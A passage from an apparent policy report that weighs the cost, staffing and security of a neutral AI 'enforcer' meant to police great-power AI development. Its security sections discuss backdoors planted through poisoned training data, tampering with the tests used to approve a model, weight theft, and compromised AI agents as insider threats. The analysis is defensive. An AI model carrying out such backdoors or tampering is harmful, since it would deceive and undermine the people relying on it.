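Leicht reaches a much higher figure because he prices a complete laboratory instead of a training run. He guesses that a coalition of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years. Its laboratory would use roughly as much compute as one major American laboratory has already scheduled, or about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. Each chip is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so together they would equal over 6 million H100s.

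| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Spending to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Existing supercomputers and rented chips for the early work | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Power plants and electricity grids | 10 |
| Electricity | 3 |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

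Leicht says he is no expert on chips or data centres and claims only to have the right order of magnitude. At least one of his estimates, the one for electricity, looks too low. The data centres would draw 5–6 gigawatts, and a year at that level would cost about $3.4 billion at $70 per megawatt-hour, more than he allows for all four years. The chips would arrive gradually, which explains part of the difference. But even if electricity cost four times his figure, the total would rise by less than 2 percent.

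His prices also suggest that the gigafactories were short of money. At those prices, chips and data centres together cost $92,000–100,000 per chip, so 500,000 chips of that generation would cost nearly $50 billion. The blueprint put EU commitments for all its planned machines at a little over €20 billion. Private investors would have to provide most of the rest.

The builder of an enforcer could leave out the company purchases and the political spending, which would lower the total to about $380–405 billion. If it also managed with half the chips, it would still need around $250 billion.

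The enforcer would also lack the income that pays for a commercial laboratory. American developers put money from customers into the next model, and Leicht's coalition might one day sell shares in the company it would own. An enforcer would have no customers, and its owners could hardly sell shares in it. Leicht thinks that the coalition's project might deploy a frontier model within two years if all went well, and that the model would help for about three months. Governments would have to keep paying for new models for as long as the enforcer had to match the frontier.

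### Who could afford it

Leicht's estimate averages $125 billion a year. The table compares this with some approximate yearly sums, converted at 0.8 Swiss francs to the dollar.

| Yearly sum | Amount | Leicht's yearly cost compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss GDP | $1 trillion | One eighth |
| Swiss federal spending | $110 billion | Slightly more |
| UN regular budget | $3.5 billion | 36 times |
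| CERN's income from members | $1.5 billion | 83 times |
| Test-ban monitoring network | $130 million | 960 times |

Switzerland would have to spend more on the project than its federal government now spends in total. International bodies are even less able to afford it. According to Leicht, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a cluster from xAI. A full year of contributions from CERN's members would cover that rent for a little over one month.

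Several neutral states could share the cost, but few are rich. Switzerland, Austria and Ireland have a combined GDP of a little over $2 trillion, and the project would take 5 to 6 percent of it every year. Countries spend that share of GDP on defence when they feel gravely threatened, but these three have kept their military spending low.

A larger bloc could pay much more easily. Leicht thinks the most likely members are the European Union, Canada and Australia, whose combined GDP is around $25 trillion. The project would cost them about half a percent of that GDP a year, and he compares the total with the special debt packages Germany has taken on. But most of these countries belong to NATO or have another alliance with the United States. The states that could pay for a frontier laboratory are therefore not neutral, and China would have little reason to trust an enforcer that they owned.

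Switzerland could easily supply the electricity for a single training run, even a very large one. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the chips used about 5 gigawatt-hours to train the large Apertus model. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 370 gigawatt-hours on the same chips, which is less than 1 percent of the electricity Switzerland uses in a year.

A permanent frontier laboratory would be harder to power. Switzerland's average demand is about 6.5 gigawatts, and Leicht's data centres would add 5–6 gigawatts, about a thousand times the 6 megawatts or so that the chips in Alps draw. He would spread the sites across places with spare power, such as Scandinavia, Australia, Spain and France. If a neutral state did the same, most of its enforcer would be on other countries' territory, and those countries could switch it off. An international secretariat has no territory, so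 it would have to place its sites in other countries anyway.

### Could cleverer methods cut the bill?

The blueprint argues that a partnership need not match the leaders' spending. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek and France's Mistral, which came fairly close to frontier performance for less money by improving the design of their models. It also questions whether ever larger training runs will be enough for further progress, and favours pursuing new methods instead. Some laboratories, including Bengio's LawZero, are already looking for different kinds of AI.

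Apertus provides some support for this view. In tests on much smaller models, the Swiss team's choices of design and training method improved efficiency by 30 to 40 percent. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, on which the maker of Cursor built its own model, took slightly less compute to train than Apertus and about a ninetieth as much as Grok 4. Alps has therefore already completed a run large enough to produce a far better model than Apertus, so a shortage of chips for the final training run cannot be the main reason Apertus is weak.

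But the final training run is only part of the cost. Leicht calls the low figures quoted for Chinese models wildly misleading, because a laboratory also needs chips for experiments, for the AI agents that help its researchers, and for much more expensive training after the first stage. The Chinese companies could also distil American models, which works only while outsiders have access to them.

A better training method might not close the gap either. If a neutral laboratory with an eightieth of the leader's budget made training ten times cheaper, it could train as if it had an eighth of that budget, but only until the leader adopted the same method. The laboratory would have to keep the method secret to keep its advantage, and the Swiss team publishes everything. Leicht also thinks a leading laboratory would probably find such a method first, because it has more researchers and can test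 more ideas. He thinks bets on new approaches are worth making, but too unlikely to succeed for a government to rely on.

An agreement that capped the size of training runs would help a poorly funded builder more than a clever method would. If the cap were 10^25 FLOP, for instance, Alps could complete the largest permitted run in less than two months, and the leading developers would gain nothing by spending more on a single run. They would still have their experience, the ability to run more experiments, and any larger models they had trained before the cap, unless the agreement made them give those models up.

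### What a detector would cost

A builder that only wanted to detect breaches could avoid most of this expense by adapting an open-weight model, with the backdoor risks already described, and spending its money on running the model. At Leicht's prices, 10,000 Blackwell-class chips in a data centre would cost about $1 billion and draw about 18 megawatts. If each chip could run ten copies of the model at once, 100,000 copies could read shipping records and satellite images. Over four years, the hardware would cost $250 million a year, about twice the yearly cost of the test-ban monitoring network and a sixth of what CERN's members pay each year.

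Checking declared data centres by repeating some of their work would not take an enormous machine either. The American and Chinese clusters in the blueprint's count add up to 1.31 million H100 equivalents. A detector would need 1,310 H100 equivalents to repeat one thousandth of their work. If the database covers only a tenth of the chips that exist, it would need about 13,000, slightly more than Alps has. The number of chips is growing quickly, but the builder could check a smaller share, since the chance of catching a cheat depends mainly on how many jobs it repeats and very little on the total.

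Switzerland or an international body with a budget like CERN's could pay for a detector of this size without much difficulty. Either would have to replace the chips every few years, and its costs would rise if the inspected states hid their projects better or used AI to generate large numbers of false leads. But even ten times the hardware would cost $2.5 billion a year, a fiftieth of Leicht's estimate for a frontier laboratory.

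## Researchers and engineers

A builder with enough chips still needs people who know how to train a model on them, and even a well-funded builder can't develop that expertise quickly. The blueprint cites Meta, which had plenty of chips and data but seems to have struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers.

### Who a frontier project needs

Leicht divides the staff of his middle-power laboratory into three groups. About seven founders would choose the direction of research. They would need to be as well regarded as the people who start leading laboratories today, because researchers judge a project by its leaders' taste in research and their freedom to act on it. About 150 senior researchers would work under them. The other 3,000 or so would be technical staff, and most of the engineers would have worked at frontier laboratories.

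Anthropic and OpenAI each employ more people than Leicht's figure of 3,000. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). OpenAI has about 5,000, according to Exame's *OpenAI já distribui média de US$ 1,5 milhão em ações* (2026). But those totals include salespeople, lawyers and cooks, while Leicht's figure leaves out most of the staff who turn a model into a product. His figure may even be too high, since Anthropic already had one of the leading models when it employed fewer than 1,000 people, although training runs were smaller then.

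### Know-how that nobody publishes

A research paper usually describes the method that worked but leaves out most of what the engineers learned on the way, such as which ideas failed at large scale and which symptoms indicate which faults. Leading laboratories also hold back much of the method, and the blueprint notes that they rely more on trade secrets than on patents.

The Swiss team that trained Apertus ran into a typical example. After the main training run it used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and further training strengthens the ones that score well. The software picked network ports (numbered channels through which programs exchange data) at random, and two programs on the same machine sometimes picked the same one. At small scale this happened about 0.6 percent of the time, so hardly anyone would notice. If each of 256 machines runs that risk, the chance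 of at least one collision is

1 − 0.994^256 ≈ 0.79

which is close to the 78 percent that Coles and colleagues give for 256 machines. An engineer who had seen the fault before would check the ports first. One who had not might suspect the model, the network or the chips, and each wrong guess could be expensive, because preparing a new version of the software took up to ten hours.

Coles and colleagues published what they learned, but their lessons come from jobs on up to 4,096 chips of one type. Companies that run much larger clusters seldom explain how they do it. A builder can get that knowledge by hiring people who have it, which Leicht calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". A researcher who changes jobs may not take code or documents with her, but she will remember which promising methods failed at scale, and this can save her new employer months of computing.

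Leicht expects it to get harder to gain the leading laboratories' knowledge by hiring their staff. Laboratories are dividing their staff into groups that know little about each other's work, and people have less need to exchange information when AI systems do more of the research. Recruits' knowledge also goes out of date as methods change, so a builder that had to stay near the frontier would need to keep hiring from these laboratories.

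### Do 87 of the top 100 researchers come from elsewhere?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* is more hopeful about recruitment. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or currently work in, countries other than the United States and China. It concludes that middle powers might "call home" a large share of the leading researchers, perhaps a majority.

The figure comes from Google Scholar, a search engine where researchers can create profiles and choose labels for their fields. The blueprint took the 100 most-cited people with the label "machine learning" on 25 October 2025 and counted 87 who were born or had a job outside the United States and China. This would include a Frenchman who has spent 20 years in California and an American who teaches in Toronto. The blueprint does not say how many of the 87 live outside the two countries, so most of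 them could live in the United States.

Citations are also a poor guide to who can train a large model. They build up over a career, so the list favours older academics, and "machine learning" covers many kinds of work besides large language models. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most-cited people in the field, was born in Britain and is an emeritus professor in Toronto, so he would qualify through either country. But he is in his late seventies and left Google in 2023. An engineer who has spent five years keeping secret training runs going may have hardly any citations. The list is therefore more useful for finding founders, whose reputation attracts others, than the 3,000 people who would work for them.

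A researcher's birthplace is weak evidence of willingness to move back, since someone who left Canada for California has a job there, probably shares in the company and perhaps children at school. The blueprint suggests that large salaries, an inspiring project and shared public control could bring such people back, but it gives no survey or examples of researchers who returned for those reasons. Ties to home would help a neutral builder even less. Canada can appeal to Canadians abroad, but Switzerland can appeal in this way only to the Swiss, and an international secretariat has no citizens to call back.

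The count does support a narrower point. Even a builder that refused to employ Americans or Chinese would have many distinguished people to approach.

### What the staff would cost

The table breaks down Leicht's staff bill of about $65 billion over four years. The last column converts his figures to a cost per person per year.

| Group | People | Cost over four years | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
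| Founders | 7 | $2.5 billion | $89 million |
| Senior researchers | 150 | $10 billion | $17 million |
| Technical staff | 3,000 | $40 billion | $3.3 million |
| Compensation for shares that recruits give up | All | At least $10 billion | One payment of about $3.2 million |

The $10 billion figure for senior researchers is too high for the salaries Leicht suggests. At $5–8 million a year each, the researchers would cost $3–4.8 billion over four years. Correcting this would lower the total by about a tenth.

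Technical staff account for most of the bill, and current pay supports Leicht's estimate of $3.3 million each. OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, including £87.4 million in wages and £167.8 million in shares, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). That is £2.3 million per person, which Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) converts to $3.1 million.

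Average pay across OpenAI is similar to the average in its London office. The company's share-based pay came to more than $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (2026). At that rate it would be about $1.8 million per employee a year, compared with $2 million in London. The London average alone can mislead because the office is so small, and a few star researchers may earn far more than the sales staff.

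Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026) points out that the share figure is a cost in the company's books, not money employees have received. They can sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, and the shares could lose value, so some might accept a smaller sum in cash. Others would want more, because investors raised their valuation of OpenAI by 70 percent between October 2025 and March 2026 and employees may expect further gains.

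Leicht's allowance for lost shares looks low, at least for people who leave Anthropic. On 30 June 2026, the company had stock options that holders could not yet exercise, worth $48.1 billion after subtracting the exercise price. Employees who leave normally lose such options. Their value averages about $9 million for each of the 5,300 employees, nearly three times what Leicht sets aside per recruit, and this excludes other share awards. Early employees probably hold most of this value, so a recent hire would cost less to compensate and a senior researcher much more.

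Recruits would also keep the shares they had already earned, which matters more for an enforcer than for Leicht's laboratory. Someone who owns $10 million of OpenAI stock would lose money if the enforcer caught OpenAI breaking the agreement. The builder could require its staff to sell their shares, but they may have to wait for a buyer if the company is unlisted.

### United Nations pay and hiring rules

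The UN follows the Noblemaire principle that an international organisation must pay enough to attract citizens of every member state, including the one with the best-paid officials. It therefore bases its professional salaries on those of the highest-paying national civil service, which it takes to be the American federal service, and aims to pay 10 to 20 percent more after tax.

That comparison rules out anything like laboratory pay, because most American civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year. A senior UN specialist in Geneva takes home very roughly $200,000, including a cost-of-living supplement. The average member of Leicht's technical staff would get about 16 times as much before tax, or eight times as much after a 50% tax. At the specialist's rate, 3,000 people would cost $600 million a year in take-home pay, compared with the $10 billion Leicht allows.

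The Noblemaire principle was meant to let an international body compete for good people from the best-paying country. AI engineers can now earn far more from companies than from any civil service, so a secretariat could argue that it should base its salaries on what companies pay. But the General Assembly sets the salary scale, and its members would have to agree to pay ordinary engineers several times what the Secretary-General earns.

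The rule on nationality is more flexible. Article 101 of the UN Charter makes efficiency, competence and integrity the paramount consideration in hiring, and requires only "due regard" to recruiting from as many countries as possible. To apply this, the General Assembly has set a target range for the number of staff from each state. The range is based 40 percent on membership (which counts equally for every state), 55 percent on the state's share of the budget and 5 percent on its population.

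If the formula were applied to 3,000 engineers, it would allocate 1,200 posts on the basis of membership alone, about six to each of the 193 states. Many of those states probably do not have six people who have trained a frontier model. The United States and China, which pay roughly 22 and 20 percent of the budget, would each get about 370 posts in all. This balance might help an enforcer politically, because neither power could easily claim that the other's citizens ran the project. But the formula would work much less well for the engineering, which requires people with particular experience, regardless of nationality.

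The UN already exempts translators and interpreters from these targets because their posts require particular languages, and it could also exempt people who train large models.

A new organisation could avoid the UN pay scale if its founding treaty gave it a separate one. CERN has its own scale, and the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund also consider what private employers pay. They still don't pay ordinary staff millions. A neutral state could set up a company instead. The Swiss state owns most of Swisscom, a telecommunications company. Its chief executive is paid around 2 million francs (about $2.5 million) a year, which is less than the average at OpenAI's London office.

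High public salaries also attract political attacks. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government-owned electricity company, pays its chief executive millions of dollars. In 2020 President Trump called the salary ridiculous and pressed the board to cut it, even though it came from customers' electricity bills. An enforcer's salaries would come straight from taxpayers.

Governments or companies could lend engineers and keep paying them, but the UN has had trouble with that arrangement. In the 1990s, rich countries lent its peacekeeping department hundreds of officers free of charge. Poorer countries objected that this gave rich countries jobs and influence, and the General Assembly ended most of these loans. Hammarskjöld worried about the loyalty of officials on loan, and there would be more reason to worry about engineers from OpenAI or Alibaba, since the enforcer is supposed to police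 those companies.

### Renting a rival's AI agents

People no longer need to do much of the work at a frontier laboratory. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, now write most of the code. Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

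Those figures come from a document meant to attract investors, and 45 times as much code does not mean 45 times as much progress, since some of it may be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Anthropic also hasn't needed fewer people. Its staff grew more than fivefold while Claude took over the coding, though many of the new employees presumably sell or support its products. But the company clearly thinks the agents matter. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

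Until it builds its own frontier model, a new laboratory would have to rent frontier agents from the companies it is trying to catch up with. Leicht budgets $3 billion for this over the first 18 months, which is about $670,000 a year for each member of the technical staff, or a fifth of their pay. The companies may refuse, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models. Leicht hopes that OpenAI might be more willing, or that a laboratory with plenty of chips could make the deal more attractive by offering to run the agents itself.

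He expects the problem to fade once the laboratory can use its own agents. For an enforcer, though, code from the early months could still cause trouble, because an American company's agents would have written part of the system meant to catch violations by American companies. Beijing would want somebody to check all of that code. If engineers really produced 45 times as much code, they could not read it line by line and would probably need other AI systems to help.

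The builder could use open-weight agents instead of renting. These lag behind frontier agents, so engineers would have to split the work into smaller tasks and check it more often. That would slow a laboratory trying to overtake the leaders, but it should matter much less to a team adapting a model for detection.

### Would people come for less?

Leicht thinks recruits would need a cause as well as high pay. The blueprint relies more on the cause, and argues that many researchers are uneasy about powerful AI being controlled by companies that answer to few people. Some evidence supports this. In October 2026, a member of OpenAI's safety staff resigned and called its internal culture "broken", according to Infobae.

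Infobae also repeats Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered OpenAI's employees $100 million bonuses and that none had accepted so far. As head of OpenAI, Altman had an interest in saying this, and several of his researchers did move to Meta in the following weeks. Those who stayed also owned shares in a company whose value was rising fast, so their refusal does not prove that they cared more about the work than the money.

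CERN, a public body, attracts excellent scientists without paying like a technology company, partly because their own universities and institutes pay most of the more than 12,000 visiting scientists who use its machines. Particle physicists also have nowhere else to go if they want to work with a collider as powerful as CERN's. By contrast, an AI engineer who wants to work on the largest models can choose among several companies, all of which pay much better than a public body would.

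Britain's AI Security Institute is a closer comparison, since it competes with OpenAI for staff in the same city. It has advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Its best-paid specialists would earn about a sixteenth of the average package at OpenAI's British subsidiary. It has still attracted experienced people, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute can offer staff access to unreleased models from several companies, which no single company could match. But it tests models and does not train frontier ones, so it needs a much smaller team than Leicht's laboratory would.

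The Apertus project also relied on people earning public salaries. The paper by Coles and colleagues has 23 authors, four from Nvidia and HPE and the rest from Swiss public institutions. The core of the project lasted about eight months, and the supercomputing centre gained expertise from it. Researchers there can publish their work, which helps their academic careers, and companies and ministries can use the result. An enforcer's builder would have to keep much of its work secret, so it couldn't offer public credit, and it also couldn't offer the pay that usually makes up for secrecy.

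Wealth makes these people expensive to hire, but it could also free a few of them to work for a cause at lower pay. Exame reports that more than 600 OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion in 2025, about $11 million each, and that about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million. A builder that needed seven founders and 150 senior researchers might find some of them in this group, for far less than Leicht's prices. But the companies appeal to the same motives. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and the company tells recruits that working there is a way to make AI safe.

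The builder of a detector could rely less on its mission to attract staff, because it could adapt an existing model with far fewer people. If it employed 300 people, as many as the test-ban monitoring network does, and paid each $500,000 a year, salaries would total $150 million a year. That is slightly more than the network's whole budget and less than 1 percent of Leicht's yearly staff costs. The pay would still be two and a half times a senior UN specialist's take-home pay in Geneva, so even a detector would probably need its own salary scale.

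## Protection against theft, infiltration and attack

Any engineer the builder hires might secretly work for one of the two powers that the enforcer is supposed to police. Both powers would have good reason to recruit the builder's engineers, either to copy the system or to alter it. The builder therefore has to keep out the world's most capable intelligence services, most of which belong to the two powers or their allies.

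### What a builder has to protect

A builder has to keep the weights secret, prevent tampering with the training, and keep the buildings running. Most AI companies worry chiefly about theft, but tampering is the greater danger for an enforcer. If one of the powers stole a copy of the weights, it could study the system, but the system would still work. If its agent added poisoned examples to the training data, he could create a backdoor like those the US government fears in Chinese open-weight models, and the rival power would keep relying on a compromised system. An agent could do similar damage by altering the training software or the tests used to decide whether the system is ready.

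The danger of theft depends on the kind of enforcer. If it is a detector adapted from an open-weight model, anyone can already download most of what a thief would get, but a system that could defeat a frontier AI system would be one of the most valuable things a spy could steal.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with about 30 experts, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and military takeover. It also sets out a widely used scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers it should stop.

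| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Fairly frequent software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | A programme to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
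| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network |

An enforcer that could fight would need SL5. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5. A system that might disarm a great power would surely be a target of one of those few operations.

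At SL5, somebody supervises everyone who enters the room where the weights are. Hardware and software come only from the organisation itself or from an extremely reliable source. If a critical machine breaks, engineers may not connect an outside device to find the fault. SL5 also requires eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. An attacker with an even chance of getting through each layer would get through two layers 25 percent of the time, four layers 6 percent and eight layers 0.4 percent. Real layers are seldom fully independent, though, and one bribed administrator might let an attacker through several of them.

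The size of a frontier model helps the defenders. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from a Washington think tank, points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or pass them on in conversation. A thief who has to send them out through a slow connection needs

time = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

If the weights fill one terabyte (10^12 bytes) and the hardware lets out 10,000 bytes a second, copying them takes 10^8 seconds, or just over three years. The connection could still carry more than 1,000 words a second, which is plenty for a detector that produces short reports from large amounts of data. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely hamper legitimate users. The limits would hamper the use of a detector less than they would hamper a company serving millions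 of customers.

The experts disagreed even more about what the top levels require. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the pessimists are right, no builder can stop a determined great power from stealing an enforcer. RAND's levels cover only theft, so a builder that reached SL5 would still need defences against poisoned data and sabotage.

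### How close anyone is to the top level

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, says that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier system and defend it against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. Nevo wants the US government to spend two to three years developing the missing tools and then build secure data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The Defense Department would provide physical security, and the intelligence agencies would deal with foreign spies. The National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would stage mock attacks every three months.

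*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements meant to let laboratories reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The requirements are designed against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, four times the yearly hardware budget of the detector described earlier. The draft covers tampering and disruption as well as theft, but it leaves some problems unsolved. Nobody has a reliable way to find data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned. Today's AI chips are also not secure enough, and their makers' security claims exclude physical attacks.

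Existing companies are well below this standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, which is not meant to stop states. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. A new public body could probably make the same mistake, given that a company with Anthropic's money and expertise did.

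A neutral builder would also lack the help that Nevo expects from American agencies. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. These leaders ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important priority. The paper discloses that some of its authors sell AI security services, but that can hardly explain this ranking, because companies cannot sell deterrence. An international secretariat cannot provide deterrence either, and a small state can provide only a little.

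Only a few states have agencies that can imitate a top-priority attack well enough to test the defences. Brundage would let the NSA test his project, but a neutral builder that did this would reveal its weaknesses to the US government. Inviting Chinese testers as well would not solve the problem, because each side could report the minor flaws and keep the most useful ones secret.

SL5 would also make it harder to pool computing power. Under the draft standard, each store of weights has to stay in a single facility, and people have to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible. Middle powers that linked their data centres across borders, as the blueprint suggests, might therefore have to choose between that plan and the highest level of security.

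### Crypto AG

Switzerland's reputation has already helped sell a rigged security product. Crypto AG, based near Zug, made machines that governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and the West German foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company and had it sell many customers machines whose ciphers they could break. More than 120 governments bought from Crypto AG over the decades, and Swiss neutrality was part of the appeal. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA owned the company until 2018.

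The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the details in February 2020, relying largely on the CIA's internal history of the operation. Few employees had known who owned the company. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, as a suspected spy and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the arrangement.

How much the Swiss authorities knew is still disputed. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in November 2020 that Swiss foreign intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services owned the company and that some of its machines were weak. According to the inquiry, the service's heads did not tell the government until late 2019. The CIA's papers suggest that a Swiss defence minister knew in the 1990s, but he has denied this.

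The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines, because they suspected the company had ties to the West. Swiss neutrality had convinced dozens of smaller states, but not the powers whose trust an enforcer would need. China could now cite this case against any Swiss builder. It could also point out that customers had the machines for years and mostly failed to find the flaw, and that a flaw in a model's weights would be even harder to find.

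### The UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq hid weapons and documents. The commission had no intelligence service, so it borrowed what it needed from governments. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and many of its inspectors were on loan from governments that still paid them. From 1996 the inspectors also listened to the radio traffic of Iraqi units they suspected of hiding weapons, and relied on governments to help decode it.

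In January 1999 American officials told newspapers that US spies had worked under cover in the inspection teams. The Washington Post reported in March that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the commission's system of remote cameras. It said the United States had used this equipment for about three years to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling the UN.

The people involved disagreed about what the spying was for. American officials said it had supported the inspections. That purpose was hard to separate from gathering intelligence on Saddam Hussein, because some of the units that protected him also hid weapons. Scott Ritter, an American who had resigned as an inspector in 1998, accused Washington of taking over the eavesdropping for its own ends. Richard Butler, the Australian who led the commission, denied that it had spied for the United States.

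By then the inspections had ended. In December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating, and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Iraq did not let the commission back in. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a body whose inspectors were UN employees under Article 100, but they did not enter Iraq until November 2002. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors from the start, so the spying was not the only reason for the breakdown. But Iraq had long claimed that the inspectors were American spies, and the reports showed that this was partly true.

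UNSCOM achieved a great deal, including the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons, and could hardly have done so without foreign intelligence. An enforcer looking for hidden data centres would also depend on intelligence from governments. A government that supplied satellite images could mislead the enforcer by leaving some out. Even an honest government would learn which places the enforcer was interested in.

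### Intrusions in The Hague and Geneva

In April 2018 four Russian military intelligence officers parked a hired car beside the headquarters of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation that had dismissed Bustani. The car contained equipment for breaking into wireless networks. Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped the operation and put the men on a plane to Moscow. At the time the OPCW was analysing the nerve agent used in an attack in Salisbury, England, which Britain blamed on Russia. The Dutch published their evidence that October. Russia denied any hostile purpose and called the trip routine.

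Dutch intelligence also protected the International Criminal Court, which is in the same city. In April 2022 a man arrived under a Brazilian identity to start an internship at the court. The Dutch identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian military intelligence officer, and sent him back to Brazil. A Brazilian court jailed him for using false documents. Russia claimed he was a wanted drug trafficker and asked Brazil to extradite him.

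In both cases the host country's agencies caught the intruders. But the Netherlands belongs to NATO and works closely with American intelligence, so Moscow could not expect the Dutch to watch for American spies as closely as for Russian ones. A neutral host might treat both sides more equally, but it would probably have fewer allies to warn it of an operation.

Hackers had more success in July 2019, when they broke into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna, including some at the human rights office. They used a flaw for which Microsoft had already issued a fix. The UN did not tell the public or most of the affected staff, and the break-in became public only in January 2020, after The New Humanitarian, a news organisation, obtained an internal report. The UN said that it could not determine the full scope of the attack, while the human rights office said that the hackers had not obtained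 sensitive information. Nobody has publicly proved who the hackers were. RAND's lowest security level requires regular software updates, so at least part of the UN in Geneva did not meet even that level.

The International Criminal Court detected an attack on its systems in September 2023 and later described it as espionage, without naming a culprit. It reported another sophisticated attack in June 2025, which it said it had contained.

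This record probably makes international bodies look both worse and better at security than they are. It leaves out many successful defences, which rarely make the news. It probably also leaves out many successful attacks, since several national security experts told RAND that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

### Who would check the staff?

A secretariat has no police force or intelligence service, so it cannot easily discover that a candidate is using a false identity or that somebody is threatening his family. Thiergart and colleagues describe the most that a private organisation could do. It would require a long personal disclosure from every employee, and for the most sensitive posts it would interview candidates and people who know them. It would repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months and require people to work in pairs near the weights. Thiergart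 and colleagues leave open whether this would be enough without a government's help.

The government best placed to check a candidate is usually his own, which is also the one most likely to have recruited him as a spy. If Beijing vouched for a Chinese engineer, he could still be a Chinese agent. If Washington then warned that he was a spy, it would probably refuse to say how it knew, so the secretariat could not tell whether the warning was true or Washington wanted to keep Chinese engineers out. The UN faced a similar problem with American accusations in 1952 and 1953.

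An official can also serve two governments at once. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat, became a UN under-secretary-general in 1973. Despite Article 100, he took instructions from Moscow, and from 1975 he also passed secrets to the CIA. He defected in 1978.

The more people have access, the harder it is to keep spies out. Suppose each employee has a 1 percent chance of secretly working for a government. Among 300 people, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 percent. If only 20 of them can reach the weights, the chance that the group includes a spy falls to 18 percent. If every sensitive action requires two people, a government needs two agents, and the chance of at least two among the 20 is under 2 percent. Governments would aim for those 20 posts, so the real risk would be higher. RAND's experts disagreed over whether a laboratory could limit access so tightly and still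 do its work.

Limiting access also makes it harder to reassure the powers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect research know-how, some of which a spy could pass on in a brief conversation. Its main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that each person learns only what the job requires. But if no Chinese or American engineer knew how the whole enforcer worked, none of them could assure their government that nobody had rigged it.

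A builder could hire fewer people and give more work to AI agents. But Thiergart and colleagues count a compromised AI model as another kind of insider threat, which adds to the doubts about renting agents from an American company.

A neutral state would have some advantages over a secretariat. Switzerland, for example, has an intelligence service and courts that can punish spies. But it would have to hire many of its experienced engineers from abroad, and its intelligence service would know little about most of them. The powers would also remember that Swiss intelligence kept quiet about Crypto AG.

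### Sabotage and seizure

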